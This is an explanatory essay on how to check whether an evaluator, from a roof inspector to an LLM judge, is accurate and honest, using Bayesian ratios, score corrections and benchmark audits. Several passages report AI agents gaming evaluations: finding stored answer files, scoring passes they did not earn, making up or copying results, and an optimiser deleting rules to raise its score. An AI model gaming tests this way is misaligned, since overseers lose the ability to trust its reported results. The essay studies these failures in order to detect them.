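# How an agent can check that an evaluator is accurate and honest before relying on it

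## What makes an evaluator reliable, and what does its report prove?

People and machines often act on what others report. A court that cannot do its own autopsy hears from a pathologist, and a company that cannot read ten thousand chatbot answers has a second AI system grade them. Here, the *relying agent* is the person or system that must decide whether to act, and the *evaluator* is whoever supplies the report (also called a witness, judge, expert or auditor, depending on the field). Before acting, the relying agent has to find out whether the evaluator judges accurately and reports honestly. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) traces this problem to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether one man can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

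Suppose a software agent manages repairs for a housing company. It hires a roofer, who says the job is finished, and the agent must decide whether to accept the work and release the money. The agent can't check the roof itself, so it asks an inspector, who examines it and reports either "correct" or "incorrect".

An inspector's approval of a roofer's work can mislead the agent in three ways. First, the inspector may be unable to tell good work from bad, perhaps because the flaw is under the tiles. Second, he may recognize bad work but not want to report it, because rejecting the work commits him to a second, unpaid visit. Third, someone with an interest in his reports may be influencing them, as when the roofer is paying him or an intruder is sending reports from his account. An evaluator in this third position is *compromised*.

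It matters which of these is happening, because the same check does not catch them all. A trial on roofs whose condition the agent already knows will expose an inspector who can't judge a roof. But a competent inspector who lies only when he benefits may pass. Passing the trial last spring is also no evidence about who has been paying the inspector since.

### Two error rates and a ratio

Two numbers describe how accurate an evaluator's verdicts are. *Sensitivity* is the probability that it says "correct" when the item is correct, and *specificity* is the probability that it says "incorrect" when the item is incorrect. The terms come from medical testing, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies them to LLM judges, which are large language models that grade the output of other models. The paper shows why both numbers are needed with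 the example of a judge that says "correct" to everything. This judge has a sensitivity of 1 but a specificity of 0, and it approves 100% of answers however many are actually correct.

Suppose the roof inspector has sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, values that Lee and colleagues also use for illustration. He then says "yes" to 90% of good roofs and to 30% of bad ones. Dividing one by the other gives the *likelihood ratio* of a "yes", which is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false:

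$$LR_{yes}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}}=\frac{0.9}{0.3}=3,\qquad LR_{no}=\frac{1-\text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity}}=\frac{0.1}{0.7}=\frac{1}{7}$$

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. To apply it, the agent multiplies the odds on the claim before the report by the likelihood ratio, which gives the odds after the report. If the agent thought the roofer was as likely as not to have done good work (odds of 1 to 1), a "yes" raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75.

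Now suppose the roofer is known for bad work, so the agent starts with a probability of 0.1 that the roof is good. Out of 1,000 such roofs, 100 are good and the inspector approves 90 of them; 900 are bad and he approves 270. He says "yes" 360 times and is right 90 times, so the agent should believe a "yes" with probability 0.25. The inspector is as accurate as before, but a "yes" is less likely to be right because fewer of this roofer's roofs are good. His sensitivity of 0.9 is the share of good roofs he approves, not the share of his approvals that are right.

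### An evaluator that may have been bought

So far the inspector was merely fallible. Add a 20% chance that the roofer has bought him, and that a bought inspector says "yes" no matter what he finds. A good roof now gets a "yes" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.92, and a bad roof with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.44. The likelihood ratio of "yes" falls from 3 to about 2.1. (His overall sensitivity has gone up slightly, from 0.90 to 0.92. All of the damage is in the specificity, which drops from 0.70 to 0.56.)

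The chance of bribery does not weaken a "no" as evidence. Bribed inspectors never say "no", because it goes against the briber's interest, so this possibility lowers the probability of a "no" by one fifth for good and bad roofs alike. A "no" is therefore still one-seventh as likely for a good roof as for a bad one.

| Belief that the roof is good, before the report | After "yes", if bribery is impossible | After "yes", with a 20% chance of bribery | After "no", in either case | Probability of bribery after "yes" |
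|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

If the agent accepts only work that it is at least 70% sure of, the possibility of a bribe changes its decision in the middle row. It would have paid at 0.75 but should not pay at 0.68.

The possibility of bribery limits how much an inspector's accuracy can help. If there is a 20% chance that he has been bribed, he would approve at least 20% of bad roofs even if he never made an honest mistake, so the likelihood ratio of his "yes" could not exceed 1/0.2 = 5. Past a certain point, effort does more good making an evaluator harder to bribe than making him more accurate.

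The example is crude in that its bought inspector says "yes" every time. A cleverer one would fail some bad roofs so that his approval stayed worth buying. An evaluator who chooses his words based on how the listener will react calls for a different analysis, but the arithmetic for a fixed slant also applies to honest sources that lean one way. *Mechanisms of mistrust* (Schulz, Streicher and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with such sources. Participants played citizens of an alien planet who judged in each round whether a blue or a green policy was better, using the endorsements of a five-member panel. Each member of a helpful panel endorsed the better policy with probability 0.75. On a random panel the probability was 0.5, so the endorsements carried no information. On an "opposite" panel it was 0.25, which makes that panel as informative as the helpful one to anyone who has learned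 to reverse its advice.

Members of the biased panel endorsed blue with probability 0.9 when blue was better and with probability 0.5 when green was better. One blue endorsement therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8 in favour of blue, while one green endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of green. If three of five members endorse blue and two endorse green, the listener should be about 81% confident that green is better, despite the blue majority.

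### A report is also evidence about its source

A "yes" changes the agent's belief about the inspector as well as the roof. The last column of the table shows the probability that somebody has bought the inspector. When the agent starts with even odds on the roof, a "yes" raises that probability from 0.20 to 0.29, because bought inspectors say "yes" more often than honest ones do.

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, modelled how much a report from a possibly unreliable laboratory instrument supports a hypothesis. Their model has four variables: whether the hypothesis is true, whether a testable consequence of it holds, whether the instrument is reliable, and what the instrument reports. In their model, a reliable instrument is always right about the consequence. An unreliable one is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with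 a fixed probability whatever the facts. In their numerical example, the hypothesis has a 1/2 chance of being true, the instrument has a 1/2 chance of being reliable, and a randomiser gives a positive report with probability 1/2. The consequence holds with probability 3/4 if the hypothesis is true and 1/4 if it is false. One positive report then raises the probability of the hypothesis from 1/2 to 5/8.

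With those values, a positive report does not change confidence in the instrument, because a working instrument and a coin flip were equally likely to produce it. If the hypothesis instead starts at a probability of 0.1, a positive report raises it to about 0.16 and lowers the probability that the instrument works from 0.5 to 0.375. In general, within this model, trust in the instrument rises when the listener already thought the reported result more likely than the randomiser's rate of reporting it, and falls when the listener thought it less likely.

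That seems like a sensible way to treat a stranger who claims something outlandish, but it also means that the listener judges the source by the listener's own opinions. In the top and bottom rows of the table, two agents hear the same inspector say "yes". The one who thought badly of the roofer ends with a 0.41 probability that the inspector was bribed, and the one who thought well of him ends with 0.23. If the sceptic is wrong and the roofer has reformed, every honest "yes" makes it more suspicious of the inspector. Three "yes" verdicts on three good roofs raise its suspicion from 0.20 to 0.84, as long as it starts each time with a 0.1 probability that the roof is good (a better reasoner would revise its opinion of the roofer too, though only as far as it still trusts the inspector). The reverse error, in which a liar earns trust by telling the agent what it already believes, is at least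 as bad.

Finding out what actually happened helps. Suppose the agent started with even odds on the roof, heard "yes", and now waits for the first heavy rain. The probability of bribery becomes 0.45 if the roof leaks and 0.22 if it holds. The earlier 0.29 was an average of those two figures, weighted by how likely each outcome seemed. In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) call learning from such results outcome-based updating, and learning from the fit with one's own beliefs expectation-based updating. They compared such strategies in simulations of agents who were otherwise optimal reasoners. In some conditions an agent that misjudged the quality of its evidence still reached accurate beliefs, and in others no strategy helped.

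People do seem to reason in both directions, from speaker to message and from message to speaker. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) studies this. How well people do it depends on the feedback. Schulz and colleagues showed participants the right answer after every round in one version of their task, and gave them only a noisy hint in another. Participants started out assuming that a panel was helpful, and in both versions they generally learned to tell the different sources apart, roughly as Bayesian inference predicts. With noisy feedback, though, they struggled to detect bias. The task was set on an alien planet to keep out loyalties and prior opinions, so people may well do worse with real news sources.

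### Goldman's five grounds

Feedback is often unavailable when a decision has to be made. Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other when he has no opinion on the subject that he trusts enough to use. The philosopher John Hardwig had called a layperson's reliance on experts necessarily blind. Goldman replies that someone who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think that one expert's reasons are better than the other's. He lists five sources of such reasons: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of further experts, third-party appraisals of the experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

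Experts' arguments help a layperson less than one would expect, because most of the premises are *esoteric*, meaning that he cannot check them. He can still observe how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every point the other makes, and the other never answers back, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman also mentions quick, smooth responses as a sign, but warns against relying on them because well-coached witnesses give them too.

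On the agreement of further experts he does some mathematics. Let *X* and *Y* stand for two experts each believing a hypothesis *H*. Then

$$\frac{P(X,Y\mid H)}{P(X,Y\mid \neg H)}=\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\neg H)}$$

The last fraction measures everything the second expert adds. If *Y* is a disciple who believes whatever *X* believes, the numerator and denominator both equal 1, and the second opinion adds nothing. The fraction is also 1 if *Y* follows *X* only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as he does so equally often when *X* is right and when *X* is wrong.

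If a second roof inspector copies the first, the agent's confidence stays at 0.75, and ten more copyists wouldn't change it. If the second inspector is just as reliable and examines the roof himself, his errors may be unrelated to the first inspector's, given the roof's actual condition (*conditional independence*). In that case, his agreement multiplies the odds by 3 again and raises the agent's confidence to 0.9. Counting opinions is therefore safe only for someone who knows how the inspectors formed them. Goldman thinks laypeople often know too little about that to side with the larger group.

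In his view, credentials are also a form of agreement, because the certifying body grants them to people who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts that it considers fundamental. Any fault in the certifying body therefore makes its credentials less reliable.

An evaluator's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study by Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors but only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. This gap alone does not show that anyone skewed a result, since companies may fund studies of the drugs that look most promising. A bias shared by a whole discipline is harder for an outsider to see, because the other experts they would consult share it.

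Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of the five. There is an obvious puzzle about them: how can someone who cannot judge the answers know how many were right? His solution is that what is esoteric today may be plain to everyone later. In the year 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will be able to check. Likewise a car owner who could not have named the fault can see that the engine runs. A string of such successes is hard to get by luck when each question has thousands of possible answers. With a yes-or-no evaluator luck goes further, since one coin-flipper in 32 gets five verdicts right in a row. (Whether a forecaster can fake a good record by choosing its forecasts cleverly is a separate question, and a harder one.)

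Most of these grounds require a little of the expertise that the layperson lacks. The layperson has to judge, for example, whether a rebuttal succeeded or whether two specialists reached their views separately. A track record takes the least expertise to judge, provided that the layperson can see the outcome.

### Who checks the checker?

Four of the five grounds require the relying agent to trust someone or something else. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, raises this problem for AI systems, asking "who or what monitors the judges?" if LLMs judge the decisions of other LLMs. According to the paper, endless chains of monitors are inevitable wherever nobody knows the right answers and nobody wants to take the experts on trust. Comparing judges helps only partly, because if two of them disagree about which answers a third system got right, at least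 one has made a mistake, but if they agree, both may be wrong.

The roof example shows roughly how much adding another evaluator can help. Suppose the agent hires an auditor to investigate the inspector, and the auditor is three times as likely to report "clean" for an honest inspector as for a bribed one. A "clean" report lowers the probability of bribery from 0.20 to about 0.08 and raises the likelihood ratio of the inspector's "yes" from 2.1 to about 2.6, which is still below 3. This assumes that the roofer didn't bribe the auditor too. If he always bribes both, every bribed inspector gets a "clean" report. Honest inspectors can't get one more often than that, so the auditor's approval is no evidence of honesty.

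In Goldman's account, a layperson confirms a few experts by results that anyone can see. Those experts then vouch for others or train them, with some loss because some teachers pass on their skill better than others. To use this method, the relying agent needs questions whose answers it can eventually see for itself, and it needs them before it has to decide. Goldman concedes that a juror listening to two rival expert witnesses has no chance to look up either one's record.

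## How is an evaluator tested when some right answers are known?

Suppose the housing company is about to strip 200 old roofs down to the boards, which will show whether each one is good or bad. Its software agent first sends the inspector to judge the roofs and records his verdicts. The workmen then find that 100 of the roofs were good and 100 were bad. These roofs form a *reference set*, a group of items for which the agent knows the right answers and which it uses to measure an evaluator's errors. The inspector approved 90 of the good roofs and rejected 70 of the bad ones, so the agent estimates his sensitivity at 0.9 and his specificity at 0.7.

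The evaluator must not learn the answers beforehand, and ideally shouldn't know that this is a test, since some evaluators behave well only during tests. A later section covers this problem.

### Correcting the raw score

The inspector now visits several thousand newly finished roofs and approves 60% of them. This raw score mixes the good roofs he rightly approves with the bad ones he lets through. If θ is the share of roofs that are really good, then

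$$\text{raw rate}=\theta\cdot\text{sensitivity}+(1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})=(1-\text{specificity})+\theta\,(\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1)$$

With his error rates he would approve 30% of the roofs if every one were bad and 90% if every one were good. A raw score of 60% is halfway between the two, so about half the roofs are good. Solving the equation for θ gives the general rule:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{raw rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}=\frac{0.6+0.7-1}{0.9+0.7-1}=\frac{0.3}{0.6}=0.5$$

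Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges, whose raw scores people often report without correction.

This inspector's raw score is too high when fewer than 75% of the roofs are good and too low when more than 75% are. It also understates the differences between roofers, so a true gap of 20 points shows up as 12.

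The same method works for grades with more than two levels. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that graded 1,000 papers on a six-step scale and gave the highest and lowest grades too rarely. It gave "weak accept" to about 312 papers when only 250 deserved it, and the correction brought the estimate down to about 265. With more levels, the agent has to estimate how often the judge mistakes each grade for each of the others, so it needs enough reference items at every grade.

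A corrected rate describes the whole batch and doesn't identify which roofs are bad. But the agent can use it as the probability that a roof is bad before the inspector reports on it, instead of assuming that probability as in the previous section. For this batch, it is 50%.

### How precise is the result?

The estimates of 0.9 and 0.7 rest on 100 roofs each, and another 100 would have given slightly different numbers. Let *p* be the raw rate over *n* new items, *q*₁ the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ good reference items, and *q*₀ the specificity measured on *m*₀ bad ones. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

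$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

With thousands of new roofs, the first term is close to zero. The other two add up to 0.00075. Dividing that by 0.36 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.046, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 41% to 59%. Inspecting ten thousand more roofs would barely narrow it, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the reference set.

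Lee and colleagues use a refined version that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each reference count. This matters mostly for small samples, and the answer here is the same after rounding. They simulated a judge with these error rates 10,000 times, using 1,000 test items and 200 reference items. Their intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except near the few true rates where the raw score is about right.

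They also mention that about 200 reference items are enough for an interval shorter than 10 points, but this figure applies only to a raw score of 30%, which this judge would produce if every item were bad. The corrected estimate is then zero, and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. Even with this cut, their formula gives an interval of 0% to 13% with 100 reference items of each kind, a little wider than they say. At a raw score of 60%, nothing is cut off, and a 10-point interval takes about 640 reference items.

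If the agent had stripped 200 of the *new* roofs, chosen at random, and counted the good ones, its interval would have been about 43% to 57%, and it would have learned more about the batch than it did by using the inspector. Lee and colleagues work out when a judge improves this kind of estimate. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.854, and even then it helps only when the true rate is near one half.

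Seven LLM judges were tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. None was accurate enough to save any labelling, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of human preferences, so whether a judge saves labelling depends on the task as well as the judge. The comparison is also more favourable to the judge if the agent can use the same reference set for many batches, or if it needs verdicts on individual items.

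### When the denominator nears zero

The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the facts. A coin-flipper has a *J* of 0, and so does an inspector who approves 90% of good roofs and 90% of bad ones. Neither evaluator's raw score changes with the true rate, so no formula can recover the true rate from it.

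The correction becomes unreliable well before *J* reaches zero. Take an inspector with sensitivity and specificity of 0.55 each, so that *J* is 0.1. His approval rate rises only from 45% to 55% as the true share of good roofs goes from 0% to 100%. Suppose half the roofs are good and he approves half of all the roofs. With 100 bad roofs in the reference set, ordinary sampling error could put his estimated specificity at 0.50 instead of 0.55. The corrected rate would then fall from 50% to 0%. If the estimate were 0.45, the agent would be dividing by zero.

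Other methods are less affected by a poor judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines one called PPI++, a form of *prediction-powered inference*. It takes the average of the human labels in the reference set and adds a weighted adjustment for how much the judge's score on the new items differs from its score on the reference items. The weight is chosen to keep the variance low. As *J* approaches zero, so does the weight, and the estimate comes to depend only on the human labels, so a useless judge doesn't distort it.

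### Choosing the reference items

The agent can often decide how many good and bad items to collect. An even split is wasteful when most of the new items are of one kind. If nearly all the new roofs are good, for example, most of the inspector's mistakes will be rejections of good roofs, so the agent mainly needs a precise estimate of his sensitivity.

Lee and colleagues turn this into a procedure. The agent first collects a small pilot set, say ten items of each kind, and estimates the ratio of the two error rates, κ = (1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity). It then divides the rest of its budget so that

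$$m_0\approx\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\sqrt{\kappa}\;m_1$$

For the roof inspector, κ is 3. With 200 reference items and a raw score of 90%, the rule gives about 168 good roofs and 32 bad ones, which makes the interval about a quarter shorter than an even split would. With a raw score of 30%, it gives 40 good and 160 bad. At 60%, it gives 93 good and 107 bad, which is so close to an even split that it hardly shortens the interval. The rule is an approximation for judges whose error rates are both small.

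A perfect record on the reference set needs care too. If an evaluator errs with probability *p* on each item, it gets through *n* items without an error with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest error rate that a clean record leaves plausible at the 95% level:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*. An inspector who passes none of 30 bad roofs in a test may still pass up to 10% of bad roofs in general. If he also approves every good roof, the likelihood ratio of his "yes" could then be as low as 10. For the roofer with a bad name, whose work is good one time in ten, a "yes" with that ratio raises the agent's belief that the roof is good to only about 53%. Showing that an evaluator errs less than once in a thousand takes about 3,000 checks without a mistake.

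The rule applies to each kind of error separately. Correctly approving a hundred good roofs doesn't show whether the inspector would reject a bad one.

### When the new items are not like the reference items

The reference set need not contain the same share of good roofs as the new items. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the inspector's error rates on good and bad roofs separately, so it still works when good roofs are more common in one group than in the other. Some other methods need the shares to match. The simplest form of prediction-powered inference adds the judge's average error on the reference set to the raw score. If 75% of the reference roofs were good, this inspector's mistakes on them would cancel out exactly, and the method would leave the raw score at 60%, although only 50% of the new roofs are good. In simulations, Lee and colleagues found that the alternatives became biased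 as the share of correct items in the reference set moved away from the share in the test set, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate did not.

But the two groups must be alike in everything that affects how often the evaluator errs. Suppose the reference roofs were all pitched and the new ones are flat, and the inspector catches only half of the bad flat roofs. If half of the new roofs are good, he will approve 70% of them. Correcting with the old specificity of 0.7 gives an estimated true rate of 67% instead of 50%, and the interval around this wrong answer is about as narrow as before. For an LLM judge, the difference might be in the length or style of the answers. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the error rates separately for, say, short and long answers, correcting each group on its own and then combining the results, but this helps only with differences that somebody has thought of.

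### Comparing two suppliers

Assuming that error rates carry over is riskier when the agent compares two suppliers, because the inspector may judge one roofer's work more accurately than the other's. Fiedler studied this problem in May 2026 with two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The models answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and wrote out their reasoning. Fiedler removed the final answers and asked an LLM judge whether the reasoning was sound and sufficient to reach the right answer. A random third of the questions served as the reference set.

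With one shared reference set, the specificity cancels out, and the estimated gap between the models is the difference in raw scores divided by *J*. A company that already has labels for its old model then needs no new ones for the challenger. In biology, Gemma 3's true lead over Qwen was 4.8 points. With Mistral Large as judge, the estimates were as follows.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | 95% interval |
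|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, reference labels from Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction took a raw comparison that already pointed the wrong way and made it far worse, with an interval nowhere near the truth. The reason is that Mistral Large approved 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Correcting Gemma 3's score with error rates measured on Qwen shifts it by

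$$\frac{\theta\,\Delta q_1-(1-\theta)\,\Delta q_0}{J}$$

where θ is Gemma 3's true accuracy, Δ*q*₁ and Δ*q*₀ are the differences between the two models in the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and *J* is the judge's value on Qwen's answers. For biology this comes to about −46 points. Separate reference labels remove that bias, but on Gemma 3's answers *J* was only 0.09, so the interval became too wide to be of any use. PPI++ got the direction right and exaggerated the size.

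Fiedler recommends measuring *J* for each model and checking whether the difference between the two values is clearly different from zero. This check gave ample warning in biology but not in mathematics. There, the difference was not clear, yet the shared correction made Gemma 3 look 8.9 points worse (interval −15.6 to −3.0) when the two models were within 0.3 points of each other. Failing to detect a difference in error rates therefore does not show that there is none. When the checks look bad, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than searching for the method that gives the nicest estimate.

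### How accurate are LLM judges?

Fiedler's measurements also give a picture of two judges in four subjects. For comparison, the likelihood ratio of the roof inspector's "yes" was 3.

| Subject | Judge | Gemma 3's answers: sensitivity / specificity | Likelihood ratio of "yes" | Qwen 2.5's answers: sensitivity / specificity | Likelihood ratio of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.89 / 0.51 | 1.8 | 0.95 / 0.57 | 2.2 |
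| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.88 / 0.76 | 3.7 | 0.92 / 0.75 | 3.7 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.75 / 0.35 | 1.1 | 0.99 / 0.40 | 1.6 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.75 / 0.44 | 1.3 | 0.98 / 0.55 | 2.2 |
| Law | Mistral Large | 0.86 / 0.28 | 1.2 | 0.84 / 0.34 | 1.3 |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | 0.77 / 0.62 | 2.0 | 0.85 / 0.64 | 2.3 |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 0.71 / 0.64 | 1.9 | 0.65 / 0.80 | 3.2 |
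| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | 0.48 / 0.89 | 4.4 | 0.51 / 0.92 | 6.0 |

Most of these approvals are weaker evidence than the roof inspector's. In law, Mistral Large approved about 70% of the wrong answers. The Gemma 4 judge was fairly lenient in biology but rejected about half of the correct answers in engineering, so no single accuracy figure describes a judge across subjects. These figures probably understate the judges' accuracy somewhat, because a model can reach the right letter by bad reasoning, and a judge that rightly objects to the reasoning then has its measured sensitivity lowered. Stronger judges are also available in late 2026.

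Errors of this size can change how models rank. Lee and colleagues used LLM judges to rank six models on Chatbot Arena and compared the results with the ranking by human votes over 100 random splits of the data. Raw scores from Gemini 3 Flash never matched the human ranking, while corrected scores matched it 37% of the time. With GPT-4.1, raw scores matched it in 86% of the splits and corrected scores in only 46%, because the small reference set added more noise than the correction removed. When they enlarged the reference set from 10% to 40% of the data, corrected scores matched more often than raw ones, 75% against 61%.

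Evaluators sometimes err consistently in one direction. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running LLM judges on contracts and software. One program had a loop that used up memory without releasing it, which would crash the program under sustained load. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, praising its idiomatic style, while a human expert gave it 1. Another program contained passwords in plain text and silently discarded every error message, yet the judge approvingly called its error handling defensive. Four rounds of rewriting the judge's instructions did not help, but making it write its reasons before its score instead of after raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 43% to 52%.

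Wahi also gives an example of why items used to improve an evaluator can't also be used to measure it. After tuning on 15 software projects, the judge agreed with the human scores on 80% of them. It agreed with the reference scores on 51.9% of the full set of 54 projects, which works out to about 41% of the other 39. The gap may have a second cause, since engineers scored only the first 15 projects and a model supplied the reference scores for the rest. These are also one practitioner's observations with models from a single family.

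### Do judges prefer their own answers?

A judge that gives higher marks to answers from its own model family may be biased, or those answers may be better. Raw scores can't distinguish these explanations, so the agent uses questions with known answers. It checks whether the judge approves wrong answers from its own family more often than wrong answers from other families, then does the same with correct answers. One model's wrong answers may still be more convincing than another's to any reader. If so, a judge from an unrelated family should also approve them more often, so the agent can use one as a control.

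Fiedler did not set out to study this, but his figures allow a small version of the test because Gemma 4 judged answers from both Gemma 3 and Qwen, a model from outside the Gemma family. In biology, the Gemma judge approved 57% of Gemma 3's wrong answers and 45% of Qwen's. This 12-point gap is weak evidence of favouritism, because Mistral Large had a gap of 5 points in the same direction and the 7-point difference between the judges is well within sampling error. In the other three subjects, the Gemma judge's gap was between −1 and +3 points, always smaller than Mistral's. Both judges also rejected exactly the same share of Gemma 3's correct biology answers, about a quarter, which suggests that something about the answers themselves led to the rejections.

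These results show no sign that the judge favors models from its own family. But this is a weak test of that bias, because the judge was grading a related model, not itself, and a question with a right answer leaves less room for taste than a choice between two essays.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to help decide whether AI agents had earned their benchmark scores honestly. GPT-5.6 Sol, an agent from the same family as the judge, received more verdicts of cheating than any other, 49 in 97 tasks, and people confirmed all 49 by hand. This shows that the judge was not unfairly harsh, but it could still have been too lenient towards a related model. Finding out would require someone to check the runs it cleared.

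### When the answer key is wrong

These calculations assume the reference answers are right, but those answers came from an earlier evaluator, who may have made mistakes. Suppose 10 of the 100 roofs recorded as bad were actually good. The inspector will approve most of those 10, and each approval will count as a mistake. His measured specificity drops from 0.70 to about 0.64, and the corrected rate for the new roofs drops from 50% to 44%. Adding more reference roofs with the same flaw would only make the agent more confident in the wrong number. Tested against these records, an inspector who never erred would have a measured specificity of 0.9, lower than the perfect score of one who had copied the records.

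Wahi describes an answer key that was corrupted when a program loaded it into a test. Human reviewers had marked whether contract clauses violated a company's rules. The program looked for a particular piece of text in each record and marked the clause as compliant if that text was missing, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. In one case, the AI agent being tested correctly said that an agreement lacked legally required tax clauses, and the test counted this as an error. As a result, an automatic optimiser that was rewriting the agent's instructions to raise its score deleted the rules about tax.

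A faulty case in a 47-case contract test revealed that some agents had found the answers. The case required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which no honest analysis would do, yet some agents scored 47 out of 47. They had found stored copies of the answers on the computer they were working on. Without access to those files, the same system scored 68.1%. Wahi now includes impossible cases on purpose.

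Public benchmarks have similar faults. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports, and hidden automatic tests check whether a model's fix is correct. OpenAI published it in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of those tasks, in which at least six engineers examined each one and 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One task's tests, for example, failed any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that were not in the task description.

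The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Tasks that reject correct solutions are bound to be overrepresented among those. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of all 500, and the number of faults in the other 362 is unknown. A search that starts from failures is also poorly suited to finding the opposite fault, tests so weak that a wrong solution passes.

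Some models passed tasks that they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them showed that it remembered the software's release notes, which named the option that the tests required. Every leading model that OpenAI tried could reproduce the original fix or details of the wording for some tasks, so a high score partly measured whether a model had already seen the answers.

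OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place, but withdrew the recommendation later in the year. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Software agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers per task separately reviewed the same 286 and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

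This selection supports a claim about the whole benchmark better than the earlier one, because every task went through the filter. However, nobody looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter let pass, so the count leaves out any faults it missed. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so even if they had solved every sound task, they must also have passed some of the broken ones. This is plausible, since some tasks were counted as broken because their tests were too easy to pass. An agent can avoid these complications by checking a random sample of the key to estimate its fault rate. The rule of three applies there too, so if 100 sampled items have no faults, the fault rate could still be 3%.

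In an October 2026 study, Sediqin and colleagues applied four checks to passes that benchmarks had already recorded. They reran the benchmark's own grading program on the saved output, and they traced the values in the answer back to commands the agent really ran, to catch results it had made up or copied. They also compared the agent's account of its work with the regraded result, and repeated the task five times to see whether the score stayed in the same band. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) met all four conditions. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, 76 of 180 did (42.2%).

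These percentages are best read as the share of passes with full support. The other passes were not necessarily false. A task that an agent solves four times out of five fails the repetition check, although the recorded solution may have been good. Other passes failed only because the grading program could not run again outside its original setting. Excluding those passes raises the first figure to 25.7%. Five repeats is also a small sample. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed band on 25% of 87 tasks in one round and on 46% of 50 of the same tasks in another.

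To test their cheating detector, Sediqin and colleagues built a reference set by inserting the correct answer into runs the detector had cleared, so they knew which runs contained an unearned result. The detector caught 36 of the 38 runs where the value simply appeared in the output, but only 2 of the 45 where code wrote the value so that it looked calculated. The first check runs the benchmark's own grading program, so it misses faults in the answer key.

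## Can an evaluator fake a good track record?

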